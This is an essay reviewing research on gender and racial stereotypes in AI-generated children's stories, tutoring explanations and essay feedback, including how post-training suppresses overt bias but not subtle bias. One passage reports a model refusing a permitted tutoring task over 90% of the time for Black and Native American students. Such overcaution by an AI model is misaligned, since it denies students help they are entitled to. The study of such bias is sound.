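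The size of the gap between 2.17 and 1.6 is also hard to trust. Raters of the human-written tutorials opened working programs with pictures, colours and sound, while raters of the generated projects read descriptions. A description can mention a food truck without saying that it is pink, so cues have fewer places to appear. Only two people belonged to both groups of raters, and one group might have been stricter than the other. The researchers did not have both groups rate the same tutorials, which would have shown any difference in strictness.

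The score also includes things other than stereotypes. A tutorial gets a worse score if children can't add their own characters or if it is too hard for beginners. Every request to GPT-4.1, including the plain ones, specified basic programming concepts and described the children as beginners. These instructions match two of the 18 statements almost exactly. This gave the model an advantage on part of the test, but it can't explain why hardly anyone called its projects stereotyped in the overall verdict.

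At least one rater judged 3 of the 16 generated projects (18.8 percent) to be aimed at boys or girls. The figure for the human-written tutorials was almost the same, at 19.2 percent. The two percentages probably come from different rules, so their similarity is weak evidence that the two kinds of material are equally stereotyped.

Graßl and colleagues write that they focus on projects flagged by at least one rater, but they don't specify the rule behind the 14 flagged tutorials. These are probably the tutorials that most raters flagged, because counting every tutorial flagged by at least one rater would have produced at least 26. Under the formula that reproduces their other agreement figures, the reported agreement of 0.578 is possible only if the raters disagreed about at least 26 of the 73 tutorials, and whenever they disagreed, at least one of them must have answered "boys" or "girls".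 The researchers seem to have gone by the majority of GPT-4.1's five answers too, since they report that it classified every tutorial as inclusive when it had the criteria, although those answers did not always agree.

Using the same rule for both sets changes the picture:

| Rule for calling a tutorial stereotyped | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater | at least 26 of 73 (36%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
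| Most raters (probable rule behind the 14) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |

The generated projects do better under both rules, but 16 projects from one model are a small sample. If one in five of GPT-4.1's projects were stereotyped enough for most raters to flag them, a sample of 16 would include no such projects about 3 percent of the time. The different formats could also explain some of the gap. Even so, the first premise seems more likely than not to hold for these tutorials, and the evidence for it is stronger than the similar-looking percentages suggest.

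### Comparisons of stories, news and captions

Other researchers have compared human-written and AI-generated text directly, though mostly in writing for adults. They rarely measure overt cues specifically, and their results conflict.

The most favourable result for the models is now dated. It comes from *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023), which compared 250 stories by American crowdworkers with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The crowdworkers wrote theirs in June 2019, before they could have asked a chatbot for help, and the models produced theirs in March 2023. Both groups continued the same short openings, in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

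A woman created the artificial human in 10 percent of the human-written stories and 25 percent of the generated ones. Same-sex couples appeared in 7.3 percent of the human-written stories and 12.5 percent of the generated ones. About 69 percent of the human-written stories kept to traditional gender roles, while 35 percent of the generated stories had the classic pair of a male creator and a female creation. Nearly all of the generated stories with female creators, and all of those with same-sex couples, came from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often gave its characters no gender, much as GPT-4.1 tends to fill a plain Scratch project with stars and shapes.

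The models were not more progressive in every respect. The artificial human, traditionally a beautiful woman, was male in 26.8 percent of the human stories and 22.5 percent of the generated ones. The generated stories were also much more alike, with many beginning with "Once upon a time" and ending with a lesson about love knowing no boundaries. Older models did worse on gender. Finkley and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their looks and associated male characters with power.

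News text from the same period seems to show the opposite. In *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) had seven models write articles from the headlines of 8,629 New York Times and Reuters articles, then compared the results with the originals. When an original contained words for women, those words usually made up a smaller share of the gendered words in the generated version. This happened in 56.6 percent of such articles for ChatGPT, which differed least from the originals overall, and in 73.9 percent for Grover, an early model. The share of words associated with Black people also fell in every model's articles.

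It was almost impossible for the models to appear less biased than the human articles in this comparison, because the researchers used those articles as a substitute for unbiased text and counted any departure from them as bias. The figures about women also cover only originals that mention women. If all the gendered words in an article are female, a generated version can match that share or fall below it, but never exceed it. A fair writer who saw only the headline would therefore often seem to be leaving women out. This problem has less effect on the average change in words about race. ChatGPT raised the share of race-related words that were associated with White people by 2.35 percentage points, and Grover raised it by 20. The news study therefore gives some evidence of erasure, with a much smaller effect in ChatGPT than in Grover, but it can't show that generated news is more stereotyped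 than news in general.

A more even comparison found little difference between human-written and generated text. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4 and two smaller models a task that crowdworkers had done years earlier. The writer reads a photo's caption and adds one sentence that must be true of the photo, one that could be true, and one that must be false. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a crowdworker's false sentence put the women in a living room, while Mistral, one of the smaller models, wrote that they were shopping for clothes.

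The researchers then looked for words that appeared with "woman" or "man" more often than chance would predict. In the crowdworkers' sentences, the words most strongly associated with "woman" included "mascara", "lipstick" and "knitting". In GPT-4's, they included "ballgown", "oven" and "baking". "Man" was associated with "wrestling" and "poker" in the human text, and with "football" and "gym" in GPT-4's. But Mistral and the third model, Llama, sometimes linked "woman" with "scientist". The models mentioned race far less often than people did, which leaves less room for racial stereotypes but may also leave people out. The method finds the words that stand out most but doesn't measure how many sentences contain them, so it shows that the stereotypes are similar in kind but not which writers used them more.

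The most recent and least favourable result comes from a 2026 article that Lee summarises in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* Its authors, Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck, studied how warm and competent women and men appear in ChatGPT's ratings, stories and images. According to Lee, they found that ChatGPT's gender stereotypes were stronger than those in human-generated content. Lee gives no figures, so the summary doesn't show how large the difference was or whether it was the same for ratings, stories and images.

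Instructions can matter as much as whether a person or a model does the writing. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write career plans for pairs of people whose profiles differed only in gender. The students worked without AI, with a model given neutral instructions, or with a model instructed to be gender-biased. Those with the biased model wrote plans that gave women less agency and suggested more stereotyped jobs for them than either of the other groups did. Their plans for men hardly changed. Neutral instructions produced no such shift. In an earlier study of biased requests, Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the only one of seven models that sometimes refused, but when it complied, it wrote more biased articles than the others did.

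Beguš's findings conflict most directly with those of Wölfle and Schmuck, whose 2026 work Lee describes, since both compared generated stories with human writing. Both may be right, because they measured different things. Beguš counted who creates the artificial human and who falls in love with whom, while Wölfle and Schmuck measured warmth and competence. A story can make a woman the chief engineer and still mostly describe how kind she is to her staff. Changing a character's job takes one word and readers can see it at once, but changing how stories describe women and men takes hundreds of choices of adjectives and verbs, and few readers would notice if only the job had changed. The models do best when studies judge single texts or look at who gets which role. In some comparisons based on word associations and average portrayals, they do no better than people, or do worse. This pattern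 fits a decline in overt stereotypes better than a decline in all stereotypes, although no one has yet measured both overt and subtle stereotypes in the same set of children's materials.

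## Stereotypes that remain in generated stories and lessons

The second premise is that generated materials still carry subtle stereotypes. Researchers can test this without human-written material by generating many texts and looking for differences that a reader of one text would miss. They have found such differences in nearly every collection, some very large and others only about half a word per story.

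### Animal stories

In the animal-story study, Finkley and colleagues asked six models to continue a story in up to three sentences. Each prompt named an animal and a place, as in "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the farm.' Upon arriving". The prompt doesn't reveal the bear's gender. The researchers collected 23,800 stories using seven animals, four places and several randomness settings, then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

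The model gave the animal no gender in 57.2 percent of the stories, calling it "it" or repeating "the bear". It called the animal "he" in 40.6 percent and "she" in 2.2 percent. A reader would not notice this imbalance from a single story, because a male bear is not unusual and calling a bear "it" seems fair.

People also prefer male animals, but less strongly. Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, had earlier worked with journalists from The Pudding, a data journalism site, to give 1,327 people a nearly identical prompt. About 40 percent wrote about a male animal and 13.4 percent about a female one. Among animals given a gender, 25 percent were female in people's stories and 5 percent in the models' stories.

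That comparison is slightly biased against the models, because people were given only river prompts. In the models' river stories, 31.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.8 percent female, so about 8 percent of the gendered animals were female. The models' neutral wording also didn't replace "he" and "she" equally in these stories. The models wrote about male animals a fifth less often than people did, and about female animals four-fifths less often.

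The models differed widely:

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

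Finkley and colleagues conclude that models which prioritise neutrality may contribute to erasure. The table only partly supports this. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it did specify one, it used "she" nearly as often as people did. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and almost never wrote about a female animal. So neutral wording doesn't seem to cause the default to "he", though it does make that default harder to notice.

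The human sample isn't representative. The Pudding recruited its own readers through social media and email, with a chance to win merchandise, and among those who gave their gender, women outnumbered men by 578 to 413. Such a group might write about female animals more often than most people would. Even so, the animals in their answers were male more often than those in 300 popular children's books that Walsh had analyzed earlier. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that most kinds of animal in those books were usually male, with frogs and wolves male more than 90 percent of the time, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

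This is therefore one of the few tests in which generated text is clearly more skewed than human writing. The main reservation is length, because a model can write three sentences without a pronoun, but a ten-page picture book about a bear would probably need one. Nobody knows how the neutral animals would then split between male and female. The result also applies only when the user doesn't specify the animal's gender.

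### Women in named jobs

Stories about people with jobs seem to show the opposite. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation and include the person's full name. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations and used software to infer the character's gender from the name. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five. For every model, men made up less than 20 percent of the characters in the median occupation. Lawyers were mostly women, although people tend to see the occupation as neutral or slightly male.

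The stories contain few overt stereotypes. The researchers ranked the occupations in each model's stories from most female to most male, then compared each ranking with two others, one from American employment statistics and one from a 2003 survey that asked people how male or female each job seemed to them.

They use Kendall's tau to measure how similar two rankings are. For every possible pair of occupations, such as nurse and plumber, they check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

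Tau compares the order of jobs by their share of women, not the shares themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women are 90 percent of real nurses, 40 percent of lawyers and 5 percent of plumbers, but 100, 85 and 50 percent in a model's stories. The order is the same, so tau is 1, even though the stories overstate the share of women in all three jobs.

All ten models' rankings were slightly closer to the survey than to the employment statistics. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, with a tau of 0.57 for the survey and 0.54 for the statistics. Leaving ties aside, this means it put about 78 percent of the pairs in the same order as the survey and 77 percent in the same order as the statistics. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, with 73 percent for the survey and 67 percent for the statistics.

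The data may explain some of this gap. American employment statistics combine "Writers and Authors" into one category, so they can't be used to rank one against the other, but the survey rated the two separately. The survey and the statistics also resemble each other, because people know that most nurses are women. A model that ranks nurses as more female than plumbers reflects both a stereotype and the actual workforce.

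Calling these the "same stereotypes" is therefore too strong. A child who reads that half of all plumbers are women encounters a weaker stereotype than one who reads that none are, even if nursing still has the highest share of women in both sets of stories. Chen and colleagues also worry that stories full of women could create new stereotypes about who does which job.

The researchers suspect that post-training explains the large number of women, because 82.0 percent of the stories from GPT-2 XL, which predates such training, had a male main character. But GPT-2 XL is also a much smaller model from 2019 that learned from different text, so post-training is only one of many possible reasons. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be more convincing.

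Women also stop dominating generated stories when the prompt doesn't mention a job. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) generated about 148,000 stories with five models. Some prompts asked only for a simple story that a child could understand, and the researchers counted male and female names and other gendered words in the results. In GPT-4o's stories, on average 72 percent of these words were male. Three of the other models were similar. The fifth was close to balanced, but it was the smallest model, and readers rated its stories lowest for quality.

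When other prompts asked for a trait that people associate with women, such as empathy, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell to about 61 percent. When they asked for a trait associated with men, such as assertiveness, it rose to about 76 percent. So GPT-4o's stories followed the stereotype, but male words remained the majority even in stories about supposedly feminine traits.

GPT-4o appears in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the request:

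| What GPT-4o wrote | How female the stories were |
|---|---|
| Openings about a person in a given job | More than 80% of main characters in the median occupation |
| Simple children's stories | 28% of gendered words |
| Stories about a talking animal | 7% of animals with a gender |

The measures differ, but not enough to explain such a range. Finkley and colleagues had expected something like this. They chose animals partly because they assumed that developers had worked on stories about occupations researchers often test, such as doctors and flight attendants, and had paid less attention to animal characters such as bears. If they are right, an audit that uses only occupations will make a model look much fairer than it is in the stories young children usually hear.

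The occupation study tested no model newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its finding that models make most lawyers women may not hold for today's models. The animal study is more recent, and it gives no sign that newer models write about more female animals, since GPT-5.1 wrote about them slightly less often than GPT-4o.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

Leo and Maya both appear in the robotics exercise and only their roles differ, so counting characters can't detect the difference between them. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) looked for that kind of difference with matched prompts. Each prompt asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words and named a narrator, such as a mother or an uncle, and the family's country of origin. The researchers sent each prompt five times for a daughter and five times for a son. With 16 models, 12 narrators and 35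 countries, this produced 62,873 usable stories.

They then counted words from published lists, including one for agency and one for communion:

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
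| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The researchers express each difference as a log-rate ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sons' rate to the daughters' rate. For agency, the ratio is 34.88 / 32.14, or 1.085, and its logarithm is 0.082. For communion, the ratio is 0.93 and its logarithm is about −0.07. A value of zero would mean sons and daughters got these words equally often.

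On a logarithmic scale, opposite changes have the same size, so doubling a rate gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, whereas the percentages would be +100 and −50. Logarithms also make it easy to combine two changes by subtraction. After a small adjustment for differences between the prompts, the figures are 0.082 for agency and −0.069 for communion, a difference of 0.151. This converts to a ratio of agency words to communion words that was 16.3 percent higher in the stories for sons.

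The difference in a single story is tiny. At these rates, a 150-word story contains on average 4.8 agency words and 7.4 communion words if it is for a daughter, and 5.2 and 6.9 if it is for a son. If the counts vary between stories about as much as they would by chance, a person given one story of each kind who always guessed that the one with more communion words was the daughter's would be right about 55 percent of the time. Over a year of nightly stories, a son would hear roughly 2,500 communion words and a daughter about 180 more.

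Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but this figure is misleading because the words were rare. The list contains only eight words, and they appeared just 320 times in the whole collection, so most children would never hear one in a bedtime story of this kind.

The difference is small but consistent. When the researchers combined the models, agency words were more common for sons and communion words for daughters, with every narrator and for every country. In 14 of the 15 models they could compare properly, the balance between the two kinds of word shifted reliably in the stereotyped direction. GPT-4.1, which wrote the Scratch projects that most educators judged inclusive, used about 6 percent fewer communion words for sons than for daughters. The largest shift came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, whose ratio of agency to communion words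 was about 49 percent higher for sons. One model can't establish a trend, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem is disappearing by itself.

Readers may not see a difference in the stories themselves. The word counts cover every character, so a story for a son may contain "brave" because it describes his grandmother. To check the counts, three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories and marked which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, family and career. They agreed well, with scores of 0.758 to 0.797 for the first four qualities and 0.850 for career (1 would be perfect agreement), though only 13 pairs were usable for career.

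The reviewers' impressions matched the word counts well only for communion, with a rank correlation of 0.672. The correlations were 0.249 for agency, 0.120 for family and 0.044 for ability, all too uncertain to rule out zero. This is a serious weakness, because the agency result is half of the main finding. Word counts can miss what characters do, as when a story calls a boy bold and determined but has his sister build the raft. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and interpret their main results as differences in vocabulary, not in the characters' actions. They also don't report whether the reviewers, on average, found the stories for sons more assertive, which would have been the most direct evidence.

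The researchers also looked for where the difference arises inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the researchers could read the child's gender from these numbers with at least 99.75 percent accuracy. They then replaced the activations at the last token of a prompt about a son with those from the matching prompt about a daughter, and vice versa, and counted the agency and communion words in the resulting stories. They did this at three layers and compared each swap with a random change of the same size.

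None of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable effect (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.744). This doesn't cast doubt on the difference between the stories, since only the child's gender changed between the original prompts. The activations may still matter, because each swap affected only one position in one layer, and the model could still use the child's gender from earlier in the prompt. The experiment rules out little more than a simple switch at those three points.

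The study supports the second premise, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot's stories are worse than the bedtime stories a family would otherwise invent, because it didn't include parents making up stories for their own sons and daughters under the same conditions. Parents might well show the same difference or a larger one.

### Girls' hair and desert villages

Earlier research on bedtime stories found larger differences, at least for some features. For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral. A typical prompt was "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The researchers listed the main character's attributes by hand in 1,000 stories and had GPT-4o do the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55.26 percent more common in stories for girls.

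Physical attributes made up 12.7 percent of all attributes, so the increase would mean roughly 10 percent for boys and 15 percent for girls. A parent might notice that difference after a few weeks of stories, but probably not after one. "Hair" and "gentle" were among the attributes most closely linked to girls, and "adventurous" and "brave" were among those most closely linked to boys. The links were weak in the full text of the stories, where even "flower," the word most strongly linked to daughters, had a correlation of only 0.15.

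The researchers also trained a program to guess from the text whether a story was for a son, a daughter or an unspecified child. It was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for always giving the most common answer. This may not be evidence of stereotypes throughout the text, because the researchers mention removing only words such as "girl", "boy" and "child". If pronouns and first names stayed in, the program could have guessed correctly from words such as "she" or "Lily" alone.

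Nationality and ethnicity changed the stories far more than gender did. When the parent was Middle Eastern, 76.3 percent of the stories took place in a desert, while 74.1 percent of the stories for white parents had a magical setting. Some settings match the country's geography, such as the mountains in 99 percent of the stories for Tajikistan, a very mountainous country. But 61 percent of the stories for Egyptian parents took place in a desert, although most Egyptians live along the Nile, many in large cities.

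Some of these cues are overt. "Carpet" and "ancient" were among the words most closely linked to Middle Eastern nationalities. A mother in Cairo who gets a story about an ancient desert city and a carpet may recognise the stereotype at once, though a parent who knows little about Egypt may not. The models therefore seem less successful at avoiding overt stereotypes about nationality than about gender.

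Rooein and colleagues make a similar argument about hidden influence, warning that the biases remaining in the stories are harder for inattentive parents to detect. The stories' average toxicity score of 0.06 out of 1 suggests that they contain few insults or other abusive language, which is all the score measures. A story about a princess with beautiful hair can score low however many others resemble it. The study did not test whether parents notice these biases, since no parents took part.

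*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) complicates the claim that only non-Western children get stories about tradition. Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols, but nearly all had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. If every country gets this plot, it isn't a stereotype about any one of them. It resembles superficial diversity, because the characters lead the same lives under different names and with different festivals. The findings may conflict because Rooein and colleagues used a different prompt, asking for bedtime stories from a parent's point of view.

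The gender differences aren't limited to English. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (*BIASEDTALES-ML*, 2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Swahili. Two medium-sized open models used words related to communion more often in stories for girls in every language. Stories for boys more often mentioned forests and rivers, and stories for girls more often mentioned kitchens and gardens, at least in the model the researchers take their examples from.

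A third, much smaller model showed almost no difference between girls and boys, but its vocabulary was so limited and its plots so generic that little in the stories could differ. The researchers therefore don't conclude that it is fairer. The same caution applies to the other studies. A dull story can score well on almost any measure of stereotyping, and a more capable model may score worse because it gives its characters more personality.

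### Lessons for different students

Lessons and feedback contain fewer characters than stories, but they can still differ depending on what the model is told about the student. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked models to explain a subject in a way that suited a student's experience and prior knowledge. The prompt gave only one fact about the student, such as income, religion, disability, race or sex.

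GPT-4o's explanation of exchange rates for a low-income student described trading apples for oranges with a friend. Its explanation for a high-income student referred to a background that might involve international business or investments. Either explanation could be good on its own, so a reader would have to see both to notice that GPT-4o had used family income as a measure of what a child can understand.

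Other cues were far more obvious. An explanation of border security for a Hispanic student mentioned "personal or cultural connections to the topic". All the models often replied to Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. In another task, which only required choosing between prepared explanations, Llama 3.1 405B refused more than 90 percent of the time for Black or Native American students and less than 20 percent of the time for everyone else. The refusals presumably come from caution about race, but in a real tutoring program they would leave Black and Native American students without an explanation.

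The examples show that such differences exist, but the study's headline scores don't measure their size. The researchers estimated the school grade for which each explanation was suitable, then standardised the results within each group of characteristics. If a model writes at grade 10.0 for one student and 10.1 for another, their standardised scores are −1 and +1. Explanations at grades 8 and 12 would get the same scores. The study found the most bias for income and disability and the least for sex and race, but this doesn't mean that the difficulty of the explanations varied most by income and disability.

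The prompt also encouraged the models to use the label, because it asked them to consider the student's experience but gave no other information about that experience. A teacher would more likely mention that a student struggles with fractions. The three most fully tested models all date from 2024, so the exact examples may no longer occur.

A more recent and more realistic test uses feedback on essays. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) had six models comment on 600 essays by real students. In one experiment, they swapped gendered words in the essays, changing "he" to "she" and "cowboys" to "cowgirls", or the reverse. In the other, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school.

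They used embeddings to compare the feedback. Embeddings turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, by about 0.3 on a scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Replacing female words with male ones made no clear difference. When the models were told about John or Emily, the feedback differed for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or either of the two DeepSeek models.

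A shift in an embedding doesn't necessarily indicate a stereotype. Feedback on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls, and feedback for Emily may use her name, so the embeddings can differ even if the advice is identical. The researchers don't mention removing such words. In their control test, two rounds of feedback on the same unchanged essay were no more alike than feedback on two essays paired at random, although comments on the same essay should have more in common. This raises doubts about what the measure picks up.

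The wording of the feedback is better evidence. Comments for girls were more often commands, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while comments for boys more often left the choice to the student, such as "You could have used". But the differences are mostly small. GPT-4o mini's score for language that supports a student's independence was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The prompt left Alex's gender open, so Alex's lowest score is odd if the differences reflect a stereotype about girls. The samples also came from groups of feedback that had already separated in the embeddings, so ordinary feedback may differ less.

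One larger difference was that Llama 3 8B used words like "you" and "your" 15.8 times per 100 words when the essay contained female words, compared with 8.5 times when it contained male ones. Some students would find this warmer and others patronising. Common Sense Media has reported that AI teacher assistants also changed their behaviour plans depending on the student's name, which could have more serious consequences for a child than a change of tone.

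The two small OpenAI models allow a rough comparison over time. Naming the student as John or Emily had an effect of about 0.2 on GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.6 on its predecessor, GPT-4o mini. But when the only clue was a "she" in place of a "he" somewhere in the essay, the effects on the two models were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.28.

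## Why training removes overt stereotypes more easily than subtle ones

AI-generated bedtime stories rarely contain insults, but those for sons still contain more words about ambition and those for daughters more words about warmth. One explanation is that developers mostly judge a model's output one text at a time, which usually catches a sentence that looks bad by itself but often misses a difference that appears only across many texts.

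### How a stereotype can survive training

A model first learns associations from human writing, both offensive and ordinary. Developers often filter this writing before training, for example by removing pages that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labels as abusive. Such a filter removes a page of slurs but keeps a thousand stories in which mothers cook dinner, because none of the stories is abusive.

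Post-training then rewards the kinds of answer that graders prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 robotics exercises before post-training. Twenty open with a line like "Boys are good with machines". In the other 80, a boy repairs the robot 60 times and a girl 20 times. The graders mark down the 20 with the overt line and give the rest equal grades. After training, the overt line almost disappears, but nothing in the grades favours girls or boys as repairers. The next 100 exercises will therefore show a boy doing the repair about 75 times and a girl about 25 times, and each exercise would look acceptable on its own.

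The standard formula for training on human feedback gives the same result. Ideally, training ends with

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(grade / β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If two exercises have the same grade, the last factor is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

Post-training could weaken a subtle stereotype, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on small preferences that graders may not know they have. If they prefer exercises in which a girl does the repairs, and the difference in grade equals β, the ratio of three to one falls to about 1.1 to one. But if they find gentle stories slightly more suitable for daughters, training will strengthen that stereotype.

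Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) propose a similar mechanism in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. People generally know what overt racism looks like, so filters and graders remove much of it. Fewer people recognise covert racism, and developers rarely test for it. Hofmann and colleagues infer this mechanism from how models behave. Neither they nor the researchers who later tested other models report the grades that developers' raters gave, so there is no direct evidence for the central step.

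### Praise for a group, insults for its dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested what models associate with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy" in the translation's opening. They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. These prompts never mentioned race, but a separate test asked the models about African Americans by name.

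When the prompt named the group, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with it most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers found no sign that the models were biased against all dialects or all departures from standard English.

To see what human feedback contributed, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor, which developers had trained without it. They rated the top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

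| Model | Group named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (no human feedback) | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 (human feedback) | 1.05 | −1.03 |

Opinions about the named group became much more favourable, while the small change for the dialect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The mechanism predicts this pattern, although the two models may differ in ways other than the feedback.

These models are now old. The prompts were subtle because they revealed the speaker's race only through grammar, but "ignorant" is not a subtle cue. The study shows that post-training can suppress a stereotype when a prompt names the group and leave it intact when the prompt only hints at the group. It doesn't show that stereotypes survive as harmless-looking wording in a story. The finding matters more for tutoring programs, because a pupil who types in this dialect may get different treatment without mentioning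 race. Hofmann and colleagues didn't test tutoring, but they found that the models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

### The same model before and after post-training

Meta released versions of Llama 3 70B from before and after post-training, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave both versions two tasks about race. In the explicit task, the model rated its agreement with a stated association, such as "black" being related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit task, it paired the words itself.

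Both tasks are scored by the percentage of biased responses, but an unbiased model would score differently on each. It should reject every stated stereotype, which gives 0 percent. In the pairing task it has to assign each word to a group, so it should pair the negative word with "black" half the time, which gives 50 percent.

| Task | Unbiased score | Before post-training | After post-training |
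|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stated stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing words | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training removed most of the explicit bias, but the score on the pairing task went from 14 to 41 percentage points away from unbiased. The mechanism only requires the stereotype to survive training, but here it became stronger.

Sun and colleagues think that the post-trained model interprets "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt is ambiguous, so its learned caution about race isn't activated. Two variations of the task fit this explanation. When the prompt specified that the words were colours, the score hardly changed (93.6 percent). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the score fell to 38.5 percent, meaning the model gave the bad words to the White names somewhat more often.

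The researchers then looked inside Llama 3 8B, a smaller version, using activation patching, which copies activations (the numbers a model computes) from its processing of one text into its processing of another. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a pairing prompt into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. If these activations represent colours, the answer "color" should become more likely. The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". It was −0.022 before post-training and 0.188 after. For the names, the post-trained model's score was −0.345, so it could represent race when the prompt made it plain.

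Their remedy is to make the model more aware of race, whereas developers often try to make a model unlearn such concepts. They trained the 8B model on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions about black and white received answers about race. Its score on the pairing task fell from 97.3 to 42.4 percent. Changing only the early layers worked equally well and did less damage, as the model failed to give a clear answer to 3.7 percent of the prompts in a follow-up test, compared with 16.8 percent when the training changed every layer.

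This is the best evidence about what happens inside a model, but the post-trained 8B model still gave biased responses to 61.1 percent of the explicit prompts, so the patching experiments explain a model that lacks the contrast found in the 70B model. Models may also pair "black" with unpleasant words partly because of colour symbolism, as in "a black day". Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its origin.

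The explanation is also hard to apply to children's stories. Characters usually have names, and the post-trained model showed no bias against Black people when names were used. A request for a story for a daughter also makes the child's gender clear. If post-training doesn't remove the differences that Muthukumarana and colleagues found between stories for sons and stories for daughters, the more likely reason is that nothing looks wrong in any single story.

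### Explicit and implicit tests

GPT-4 can pass one kind of bias test and fail another. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4 on existing tests. One includes questions that can be answered only by assuming a stereotype, and GPT-4 correctly replied that it had too little information 98 percent of the time.

They then gave eight models a word-pairing test like the one Lim and Pérez-Ortiz used with Rebecca and John. GPT-4, for example, had to label seven science subjects and seven arts and humanities subjects "girl" or "boy". In a typical answer, five of the seven subjects it labelled "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it labelled "boy" were sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1, so this answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 is unbiased and 1 is the maximum.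 Across the models, 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health showed up in the pairings.

Some of their other prompts resemble school tasks. In one, the model describes a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition and suggests which of them should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Either answer looks harmless on its own, but across many such decisions the models tended to disadvantage the marginalised group. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. In 91 percent of cases, it agreed that female students should study science, but when it had to assign science to either a woman or a man and humanities to the other, it tended to give science to the man.

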